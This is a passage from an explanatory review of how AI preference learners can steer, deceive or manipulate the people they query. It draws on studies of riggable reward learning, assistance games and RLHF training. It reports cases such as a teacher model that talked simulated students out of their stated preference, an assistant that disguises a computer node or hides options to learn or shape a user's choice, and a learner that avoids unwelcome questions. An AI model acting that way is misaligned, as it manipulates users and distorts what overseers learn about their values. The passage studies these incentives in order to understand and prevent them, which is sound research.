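Asking and persuading can overlap. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested eight strategies, including "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views before arguing. Another was moral reframing, which ties the argument to the person's core values. A learner that has just asked about someone's values has the information it would need for moral reframing.

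### Measuring what questions reveal and what they change

Li and colleagues' 2023 study appears to be the only one that measures both what a language model's questions reveal and whether they shift people's judgments. People interviewed by the model answered "yes" to each test question about as often as people who had written a paragraph instead, and the researchers concluded that the interviews had no effect on people's preferences.

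The test was too crude to support that conclusion. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic. Even pooling all three kinds of interview would compare roughly 75 people with 25. On a question that divides people evenly, two groups of that size could differ by 23 points by chance, which is more than the 21-point effect of an openly persuasive conversation. The researchers also didn't record anyone's views before the interview, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out. And the comparison group had just put its preferences into words, which is itself a query.

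*DeliberationBench* (2026) has a better design for measuring shifts in people's views. People discuss policy with a language model that has no instructions to persuade them, and report their views before and after. A control group chats about travel. The researchers compare the changes with those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss policies with one another. But the conversations aren't designed to find out what participants value, so the study can't show how much a shift reduces or increases what a learner finds out.

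GATE and OPEN both asked users about something close to a value shift. OPEN's users rated how far the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't considered before, and Li and colleagues count such new considerations as a benefit of GATE. They may well be a benefit, but someone who hears a new consideration might apply a value she already had or form a new one, and her rating of the chatbot doesn't show which.

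## When does a learner gain by steering the answer?

A learner has a steering incentive whenever its score improves if a person gives a particular answer, or comes to hold a particular value, regardless of what she valued before. If a screen layout accidentally pushes the woman on the kidney committee toward patient B, the learner gets misleading data and gains nothing. But if its score rises whenever someone picks B, then optimizing that score, whether by planning or by trial and error, will tend to favor layouts that push people toward B, even if nobody intends it.

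### Two queries and two ways to score them

In this example, which uses invented numbers, half of a group of people put dependents first and half put life-years first. The learner can ask each person query A or query B. The answer to query A matches the person's values 80 percent of the time. Query B reveals nothing about the person, but after being asked it, 95 percent of people put life-years first, whatever they valued before.

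| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left about what she values now | 0.72 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Drop in that uncertainty, from 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Information about what she valued before the query | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Best guess is right about what she values now | 80% | 95% |
| Best guess is right about what she valued before | 80% | 50% |

The learner asks B if it is scored on its remaining uncertainty, and A if it is scored on what it has learned about the value she held before the query.

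The usual tests wouldn't catch the problem. If a developer checked each learner by how well it predicted people's later choices, the one that asked B would look better. Asking A afterwards wouldn't help either, because once B has changed what people value, their answers to A depend only on the new value.

The standard information gain formula scores query B at zero because its model assumes that people's values stay fixed, which makes B's answers uninformative. If an engineer improved the model so that it correctly predicted how queries change people, but still scored each query by how much it reduces uncertainty about the person's current values, the learner would start asking B. So a more accurate model of people can give a learner an incentive to steer them that a cruder model wouldn't.

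A learner with no incentive to steer the answer can still influence people. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* shows people movements that differ on the features it is still unsure about, which draws their attention to those features. If someone comes to care more about those features as a result, that is a side effect. The robot calculates its score from a model that treats the person's weights as fixed, so changing them does not raise its score.

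### A teacher that preferred certainty

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach, and something close to the two-query example happened. Each simulated student preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After every turn, a separate model guessed which the student preferred. The teacher earned a reward for the quality of the conversation plus a bonus that depended on those guesses.

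The researchers tried several bonuses. One rewarded the teacher when the guesser gave a higher probability to the student's true preference. Another rewarded any change in the guess, and a third rewarded certainty, whether or not the guess was right. A larger language model then compared each teacher with one that had no bonus and judged which had adapted better to the student.

| What the bonus paid for | Wins with students who preferred stories | Wins with students who preferred hands-on activities |
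|---|---|---|
| A more accurate guess | 94% | 56.5% |
| Any change in the guess | 66.5% | 81.5% |
| A more certain guess | 0.5% | 96% |

The teacher with the certainty bonus pushed everyone toward hands-on activities. In one lesson on the circulatory system, a student said they loved stories and games. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and suggested experiments. The student agreed, adding, "I learn best when I can actually do things." The guesser could then be confident because the student had stated a preference for hands-on learning.

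Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They attribute it mainly to the reward for conversation quality, which didn't account for what each student wanted, and they saw similar behavior in the teacher without a bonus. The certainty bonus may not have caused the behavior, but it did nothing to discourage it. The judge also rated this teacher's conversations higher in quality than those of any other version it compared, so a developer who checked only quality would probably have chosen it.

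Rewarding any change in the guess didn't cause the same collapse, even though that reward also didn't depend on whether the guess was right. But it may have biased the lessons in the same direction. In direct comparisons with the teacher rewarded for more accurate guesses, the teacher rewarded for any change won 83.5 percent of the time with hands-on students and only 8 percent with those who preferred stories.

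The students were language models instructed to prefer one style, so the experiment can't show how easily real students would give in. The researchers had also assigned each student's preference beforehand, so they could reward the teacher for identifying the original preference. With a real student, they would have to ask what the preference was, and if they asked after the lesson, a teacher that had changed it would still receive the full reward for accuracy.

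When the teacher received the bonus on every turn with an accurate guess, and not just when the guess improved, it learned to prolong the conversation. A learner with that incentive has more chances to influence people, even if it doesn't gain from any particular answer.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

A learner that acts on what it learns has another reason to steer the answer, because some values are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose the kidney learner will also run the allocation and be scored on how well the results match the weights it has learned. If saving life-years is easier than helping dependents, the learner will score better when the committee member ends up putting life-years first.

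Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyze learners that find out what to aim for while already pursuing it. They describe a learning process as a rule that turns everything the learner has done and observed into probabilities over reward functions. To see whether the learner can push the result, they calculate the average conclusion:

average conclusion = sum over possible histories of (chance of that history, given how the learner acts) × (reward function learned from it)

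The process is riggable if the learner can change this average by acting differently, and unriggable otherwise. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning the right reward function depends only on facts outside the learner's control. The learner's actions can then affect how much it discovers about those facts, but not the facts themselves.

In their example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child gets 10 points for becoming a banker if banking is the right goal, and 1 point for becoming a doctor if medicine is. The child asks one parent, and that parent's answer settles which goal is right. The child's beliefs about what the parents will say determine what kind of process this is.

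| The child's beliefs about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

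If the parents agree, there is a fact to discover, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If the child already knows that they disagree and how, the child learns nothing by asking, but can choose the banker's reward function by choosing to ask the mother.

When the parents answer independently, the child can't favor banking by choosing whom to ask, since the odds are even either way. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, banking becomes the right career if the child asks her, and medicine if it asks him. No fact about the family settles which is right, so the child's choice partly determines the answer it is supposed to discover.

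A riggable process can lead a learner to do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother costs one point whichever career is right. The child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. But asking her lowers the score under either goal, from 10 to 9 if banking is right and from 1 to 0 if medicine is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner never makes such a choice if the process is unriggable. They also prove that for any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions makes an optimal learner do so.

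### A chess player that swaps its goal

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to win for its side. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that the program is rewarded when its opponent wins.

The program ends up with the goal "white wins" half the time whether or not it presses the button, so the average conclusion is the same and the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the program presses the button. In every game, this reverses what it was meant to learn.

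Queries could have a similar effect on people, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a group's average unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is true in a limited sense. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history, so the same behavior is best under both. This may require adding possible worlds and mixing the reward functions in odd ways.

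For the parents who answer independently, the construction goes like this. If both parents would say banker, the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears the mother say banker doesn't know which of these two worlds it is in, and they are equally likely, so it averages them:

½ × (1.5 banker − 0.5 doctor) + ½ × (0.5 banker + 0.5 doctor) = banker

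The child reaches the same conclusion as before, but it is now formally a belief about the world. The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because it also covers the chess program. Some uninfluenceable learner with suitably odd reward functions would press the same button. A learner can therefore have no control over its conclusion and still reach one that doesn't reflect what anyone values.

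### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as a program on a small grid. It could collect money, worth 10 points if banking was the right goal, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if medicine was. It lost 0.1 points with every step, and the father stood closer than the mother. If the program asked neither parent, it gave the two goals equal weight. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and trained the program by trial and error, 1,000 times for each setting.

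| What the parents would say | What the program learned to do | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Either answer, but the same one | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

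In the first setting, the program went to the mother for an answer it could already predict. Going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9 points only if it had already accepted that banking was right. In the second setting, either parent would have told it to fetch the stethoscope, so it avoided them both. While it stayed uncertain, the money counted for half its full value, which was still more than the stethoscope was worth.

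A learner can also steer the answer by avoiding a question, which is easy to overlook because the transcript still contains only fair questions, with no leading wording. For example, a learner with the same incentive that asks people how to allocate kidneys might never ask about dependents if it expected the answer to make its job harder.

These results assume a learner that maximizes its score under whichever reward function it ends up with, and that can predict or learn what its actions will lead people to say. The theorems also cover only a fixed number of actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues offer a remedy based on what people would have said had the learner acted differently. They also point out that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so preventing rigging means settling a great deal in advance. But designers often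 want people to be able to correct a learner because they can't settle everything in advance.

### An assistant that shares the person's goals

One way to remove the incentive to change someone's values is to score the learner by the values she actually has. An assistance game is a model that does this by giving a person and an AI assistant the same reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to infer what she wants from her actions, and its score depends on whether she gets it.

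Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the plans. In one case it built the walls too high. When the player removed one block, the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks. The researchers argue that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function and not on human feedback. In their game, the plan for the house is set before play begins, so the assistant can't gain by making the player want an easier one.

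Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that such an assistant may still have reasons to alter what the person sees. They study games in which neither side sees everything. An action interferes with observations if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They call this "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for it and still form accurate beliefs.

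An example in their work supports the case for assistance games. Suppose an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns her 1 point if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it failed. Without a report on the installation, her best choice is to do nothing and get 0. With a report, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked, and gets 0.5 points on average. The assistant therefore turns error reporting on, whereas earlier research found that training on human ratings can reward hiding errors.

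### Changing the options to learn a preference

In their next example, a woman chooses between two computers, or nodes, in a shared cluster. Each node is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and slightly about AMD versus Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose a node for today's job and will later choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Today's choice is worth up to 1 point and the later one 10.

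Suppose both of today's nodes have CPUs. If the assistant shows her the truth, she picks her preferred brand and gets 1 point, but the assistant learns nothing about GPUs. If its initial odds are even, it will later guess right half the time, which adds an average of 5 points and brings the average total to 6.

The assistant can instead make one of the nodes look like a GPU node. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, so the later decision is worth the full 10 points. Today she gets her preferred brand only by luck, which is worth half a point on average. The total is 10.5, so showing her a false choice gains her 4.5 points.

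The assistant gains here by replacing an uninformative question with an informative one, and it deceives her about what she is choosing. This differs somewhat from the incentive behind query B, because the assistant doesn't gain by making her choose one type or the other, and her preference between them stays the same. Scoring a learner only on information about the value she held before the query removes the incentive to change her values, but the learner would still gain by deceiving her in this way.

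The result assumes that she chooses naively, meaning she picks what she likes best from what she sees. If she and the assistant had agreed on a code, such as choosing the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs", the assistant would not need to alter the screen, but people are unlikely to use such a code.

The obvious remedy is to ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she and the assistant can message each other freely, there is always a best solution in which she chooses naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. Letting only the assistant send messages isn't enough in the cluster example, because she has the missing information. Messages from the assistant matter when it knows something she doesn't. For instance, if she is choosing from a list of software versions and can't tell which will work on her machine, an assistant that can't message her may hide the ones that won't.

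The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort, can carry everything each side knows, and always get through correctly. The researchers acknowledge that communication does take people time and effort, and that misunderstandings will sometimes occur. They chose the cluster example with repeated decisions in mind, where asking each time would be a burden. A designer who heavily penalizes each question therefore makes covert tests more attractive by comparison.

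A learner can also arrange an informative choice honestly. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cooks with someone who wants one of 30 meals but doesn't say which. Salad and stew start with many of the same ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ingredients that remain, so the person has to take a step that reveals her goal, such as putting the kale in a bowl or a pan. The robot plans several moves ahead, weighing how informative her next action will be against progress on the meal. In the experiments, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did.

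The person sees the real ingredients and makes a real choice, and the robot gains nothing from her choosing one meal over another. But the method assumes she has a single goal throughout. If she hasn't decided between salad and stew, having to place the kale might lead her to choose one, and the robot would record a goal it had helped to create.

### When a summary beats the manual

The assistant can also gain by withholding information that might lead the person to make a mistake. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, a woman has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a summary, which says only which is better.

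The researchers use Boltzmann rationality as their model of human error. With two options, it has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, so she is more likely to choose the worse one when the expected values are close. With the summary, the better setting is always worth 4 points on average.

| | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better setting when it is worth 7 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
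| Picks the better setting when it is worth 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Average value | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The assistant shows her the summary rather than the manual because she would sometimes learn from the manual that the choice hardly matters, and would then choose carelessly. This is a steering incentive, since the assistant does better when she gives a particular answer, though here that answer is also better for her. Letting the two talk wouldn't remove the incentive, because neither knows anything that the other needs to hear.

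The advantage is small and depends on how reliable she is. If her choices were half as sensitive to differences in value, she would average 3.71 points with the manual and 3.52 with the summary. The calculation also doesn't include the manual's length, even though the intuition behind the example is that long manuals are easy to misread. It assumes that someone who has just read which setting is better will pick the other one 27 percent of the time because the difference in value is small. That error rate seems more plausible when she finds the choice hard to judge than when the manual gives her the answer.

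The same researchers also simulated a person choosing among five products. She saw one attribute of each product, the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them, and the assistant could hide products from her. When the assistant had no information of its own, hiding anything made her worse off. The more the assistant knew that she didn't, the more useful it was to hide products. When her choices were close to random, its best policy was to hide all but one product and in effect choose for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did.

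In all these games, the person's reward function is fixed from the start, so the assistant can mislead her about the world or limit her options but can't change what she wants. A real assistant could meet the games' mathematical conditions and still change what she wants, because its model doesn't include that possibility.

### Which training methods create the incentive?

The incentive depends on what the score counts as correct, and on whether the system that asks the questions also benefits from the answers.

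| Training method | Are asking and optimizing joined? | What could steering gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed survey, followed by a fixed policy | No | Nothing |
| Active selection with a model of fixed values | No, if the learner only asks | Nothing by its own calculation |
| One round of ratings, then training on a frozen reward model | Mostly not | Better scores, but no change in the reward model |
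| Repeated rounds of ratings and training | Yes | Better scores and a more favorable reward model |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations with live users | Yes | Better ratings, more certainty or easier goals |
| Training to ask questions about a known answer | Yes, but the answer is fixed | Nothing, if the simulated user holds firm |
| Assistance games | Yes, but the goal is fixed | More informative choices and fewer mistakes |

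Freedman and colleagues' work on kidney exchange is an example of the fixed survey, because asking a question could not bring the learner any reward from the simulated allocation that followed.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots, whether the chatbot can gain by steering people's answers depends on when developers collect them. In the simplest version, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and freeze it before the chatbot learns to score well. The chatbot can't alter the reward model, but it can learn to produce replies that people overrate. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding single replies discourages the chatbot from asking clarifying questions, so separating its training from the collection of feedback in this way can also reduce how much it learns about the user. If developers then collect new comparisons of the updated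 chatbot's replies, the chatbot produces the replies that people judge and benefits from those judgments.

Training a learner on whole conversations ties its questions most closely to the reward it optimizes. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password but earns a reward when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to give the password away while asking. A value learner that gains when users confirm its guess about them has a similar reason to lead them to that answer.

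Several recent methods train language models to ask better clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a question earns a reward if the user's reply makes a frozen predictor more confident in the known correct answer. The simulated user knows the intended answer from the start, so talking the user into something else would lower the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also uses a strict simulated user, which answers several candidate questions so that training can favor the most informative ones.

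The information reward in *InfoPO* (2026) depends on how much a reply changes what the model is likely to do next. A model could exploit this by asking broad questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", to get long replies that change its next action without supplying what the task needs. *InfoPO* checks for this by comparing such questions with targeted ones. An answer that the question suggested could also change the model's next action, so this kind of reward alone wouldn't distinguish discovering a preference from planting one.

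Simulated users remove the incentive to steer answers only if they don't give in, and the simulated students who preferred stories sometimes did. If a simulated user never gives in, the model gains nothing from leading questions during training, but it isn't penalized for them either, as long as the answers are still informative. It may then ask real people leading questions by accident. If its developers go on to train it on those conversations and reward it for confident conclusions or satisfied users, leading questions will start to increase its reward.

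## When does influencing an answer count as manipulation?

On most accounts, influencing an answer counts as manipulation when the influence is hidden, leads the person into a mistake or works by pressure instead of reasons. Changing someone's answer isn't manipulation in itself. If the woman on the kidney committee picks patient A, learns that patient B has three children after all and switches to B, nobody has manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count, so the same question can be manipulative on one account but not on another.

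### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys attempts to define manipulation.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do that if it worked as well as people imagine. But guilt trips and flattery don't bypass anyone's reasoning completely, so a strict version of this definition leaves them out. A loose version that covers every non-rational influence wrongly includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo tries to avoid both problems by proposing that manipulators use a person's reasoning and deliberately interfere with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has.

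Other philosophers think that manipulation has to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This definition fits framing effects well but nagging poorly. People who read about deaths instead of survivors seldom notice that the wording has influenced them, while a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone hides nothing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the same problem with guilt trips and treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a requirement.

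Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. By these standards, beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever is relevant to the choice. The standard for attention matters for question design because even an accurate question can make someone dwell on a minor feature.

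Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out cases of pure pressure, such as a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, because the patient believes nothing false. Noggle's more recent account, from 2025, covers both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works through a mistake. A trick gives the person a faulty belief, emotion or focus, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgment.

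The leading version of the kidney question does some of each, because it states a guess about the woman's values as fact and flatters her into going along. It is less clear whether the influence is hidden, since she can read every word but may not notice what the question leaves out.

### Does the learner have to intend it?

Many definitions require the manipulator to intend something, and it is hard to say what a learner intends. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe influence by AI systems along four axes:

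- A system can have an incentive to influence someone, much like the steering incentives already described. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person's beliefs or preferences.
- It has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behavior will affect its objective. One sign is that it finds another way to influence people when the first stops working.
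- Its influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- It does harm if she ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise.

Here is how three cases described earlier might score. Several of the entries are debatable.

| Influence | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A screen layout that happens to favor patient B | No | No | Yes | Wrong weights |
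| The teacher model that talked students into hands-on lessons | Yes | Hard to say | Partly | Lessons that didn't suit them |
| The assistant that disguises a computer to learn which type the user prefers | Yes | Yes | Yes | None on average |

Few people would say the accidental layout is manipulation, although it is covert and harmful. The disguised computer looks much more like manipulation, even though the user is better off. This matches a common view among philosophers that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person.

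Carroll and colleagues don't combine the axes into a single definition because each is hard to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and a system without one could still manipulate someone by accident. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but ignoring it means counting accidental influence as manipulation. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires deciding what would have happened without the system and which changes are bad, and this can be politically contentious. The researchers think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. Coercion seems like the wrong word for nagging, which most people can refuse.

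Lawyers face the same difficulty. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to an AI based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or foreseeable effects. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons to respond as the influencer wants. His definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. By that standard, a designer who lets a language model optimize the wording of its questions without ever checking how the wording affects people may be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned. The standard is demanding, though, and much ordinary software would fail it.

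### Telling people what to pay attention to

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu describe a robot that openly tries to influence how people answer. They asked 12 people to compare pairs of simulated movements by a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. They told everyone to value four things: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, staying away from a laptop, and staying away from a person. The robot started with demonstrations from a simulated teacher who had ignored one of these, such as the distance to the laptop.

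In half of the conditions, the screen displayed a message that the robot was uncertain about the neglected feature, followed by "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The researchers also varied the robot's initial assumptions. The standard prior relied on the demonstrations for every feature, while the informed prior left the robot uncertain about the neglected one. Each participant answered 20 questions in each of the four conditions.

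| Prior | Told what to focus on? | Workload, from 0 to 100 | Average rank (1 = liked best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The instruction made the questions feel easier and clearer, and it helped the robot find movements that scored well on the four objectives. It helped about as much as the informed prior, and the two together worked best. But people didn't feel the questions covered the important parts of the task any better, and the differences in rank could be due to chance.

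The researchers also compared the workload with that of an earlier group of 12 people, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was not significantly different, at 17.4 against 24.2, and leaving out physical demand narrowed the gap to 20.1 against 22.7. The study therefore doesn't show that comparisons took less thought.

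The instruction also has a drawback, which showed up in simulation. A simulated person who follows it answers as if the other features didn't exist. Her answers can teach the robot that she wants the mug kept away from the laptop, but not how much tilting she would accept in exchange. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few of these answers and then declined. The squares of the robot's weights can't add up to more than 1, so a large weight on one feature limits the others. Suppose the right weights for laptop distance and an upright mug are 0.71 each. A run of consistent answers about the laptop might push that weight up to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for keeping the mug upright.

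Some participants noticed the problem with being told to put a named feature ahead of the others. One was unsure how far to take this, and another had liked balancing the features without guidance. A participant who kept balancing them would also have misled the robot, which assumed that people were following the instruction. For example, if she chose a path near the laptop because the alternative would have spilled the coffee, the robot would have inferred that she didn't mind the path being near the laptop.

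This is hardly manipulation. The robot told people what to attend to and why, and it had no stake in which answer they gave. By Noggle's standard for attention, ignoring a tilting mug would have been a mistake if people were judging which movement was better overall. But the robot treated their answers as judgments about one feature, so people who followed its instructions made no mistake.

The same instruction would be more worrying on the kidney committee. In the robot study, distance from the laptop mattered because the researchers had said so. But the kidney learner is supposed to find out how much life expectancy matters, and a woman who reads "please focus on life expectancy" could reasonably take that as a hint that it matters a lot.

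### Training people to fit the algorithm

Researchers can try to make people behave more like the learner's model of them, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, aiming to change how people turn their values into answers without changing the values themselves.

Participants watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. It lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. A learner could assume that people prefer the path that collects more points (partial return) or the path that comes closer to the best possible play (lower regret). In an invented example, the vehicle starts six moves from its goal. Path A takes two moves in the wrong direction to pick up a coin, and path B takes two moves straight toward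 the goal.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected on the path | −1 | −2 |
| Best final score still possible | 41 | 44 |
| Shortfall from the best score | 3 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time if they compare points, and B 95 percent of the time if they compare shortfalls. A learner based on the wrong assumption about which they compare will infer the wrong things about what they value.

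The researchers tried three ways of making people's answers fit one assumption or the other. In the first, groups of about 40 people saw either the points or the shortfall next to each path. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their answers moved clearly toward whichever number they saw. In the second, groups of 10 learned to calculate one of the numbers and practiced choosing by it. This also worked, although people who had learned to use the shortfall didn't keep using it in a new game, perhaps because they were tired.

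The third method changed only the question. The control groups read "Which path do you prefer?", and other groups of nine or ten read one of the alternatives.

| Question | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Compare points collected | A small shift in that direction |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Compare shortfalls | No clear shift |
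| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Compare expected results, on a map with random tunnels | No clear shift as intended, but a shift toward comparing shortfalls |

The statistical tests compared individual answers and the groups were small, so a couple of unusual participants could have influenced the results. If the unintended shift is real, it shows that good intentions are not enough to prevent influence, because the researchers chose that wording carefully and it still moved people toward a different rule.

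In most of these experiments, the learner recovered better reward functions when people's answers fitted its assumption. It did worse when people were trained to compare points, even though they had learned the rule well. A learner may therefore still fail to work out what people value when their answers conform to a model.

In the disease problem, someone reverses her choice even though nothing relevant has changed. The reworded questions influence people differently. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" asks about something other than preference, and someone who answers by counting points has understood it. The participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen the words to suit an algorithm, so the purpose was hidden. But understanding a question isn't a vulnerability, so Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't seem to apply. It would be a mistake, though,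 for a developer to present answers about immediate outcomes as evidence of what people want overall.

Showing people scores is harder to defend outside a laboratory. The researchers could calculate each path's score because they had made up the rules. An AI that is still learning what someone values could show only scores based on its own estimate, and the person's answers might then drift toward that estimate and seem to confirm it.

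Neither study can show whether the influence changed anyone's values. Both groups of researchers told participants what to value before asking them anything, which let the researchers check whether the learner had found the right reward function. A participant could have ended up caring more about keeping hot drinks away from laptops, and the results would not show it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their method as leaving the underlying reward function unchanged, but this was an aim of the design, and they did not measure it.

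### What if there was no value to distort?

A question can distort someone's values only if she already has some about the matter. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was "not initially inclined to do". But many people have no initial inclination about how to rank kidney patients, and the evidence on constructed preferences suggests that they often form a view while answering. If the question helped to create that view, there was no earlier one for it to distort.

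This objection is weak when people already hold firm views, as nearly everyone seemed to on the easy kidney pairs. It applies mainly to unfamiliar and closely balanced choices, which are often the ones an active learner asks about.

The wording of a question can have more influence on people who are undecided than on people with firm views. Suppose 80 percent of undecided people come to favor life-years after reading one wording, and 30 percent after reading another. Whoever picks the wording then has a large say in what those people will value. A designer might answer that every question needs some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges by pointing out that passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

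Definitions based on how an influence works also survive the objection. Suppose the woman decides that dependents shouldn't count because she believes a false statement on the screen that all the patients' children are grown up. Her value is new, but it rests on a false belief, so on Noggle's trickery account she has been manipulated, whatever she valued before.

Another reply is to ask whether she endorses the new value when she reflects on it. Carroll and colleagues mention that one could ask people after a change whether they approve of it. But the influence may also have shaped the judgment she uses to approve of the change. The people who defended an AI reply they had actually rejected sounded sincere too. A stricter test is to explain to her how the question influenced her and then ask whether she wants to keep the value. She can re-examine an argument that changed her mind, but if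 the order of the features on the screen changed it, she has no reason to keep the new value.

Whether someone has consented to being influenced depends on what she agreed to beforehand. Carroll and colleagues think that a person who asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics could meaningfully consent to that influence. A committee member could likewise ask an AI that is learning her values to challenge her views. But her agreement covers only what she understood, and even the designers may not know which questions will change her mind. She also can't consent for the patients on the waiting list, who have a stake in what the committee comes to value.

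People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. The woman may have no view about dependents and still be sure that she doesn't want her view to depend on which patient appears on the left. She held that preference before the learner asked her anything, so a learner that exploits the layout goes against something she already valued. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because it holds even if she had no prior opinion about allocating kidneys.

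Meta-preferences have problems too, since people may construct them on the spot when asked. Carroll and colleagues add that companies have a conflict of interest. Facebook could ask people how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, but might lose money by respecting the answers. It would also be wrong to act on some meta-preferences, such as a wish to stop caring about strangers.

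### Which self gets to judge?

Sometimes a change in a person's values is good by their old values but bad by their new ones, or the reverse. Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, using a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

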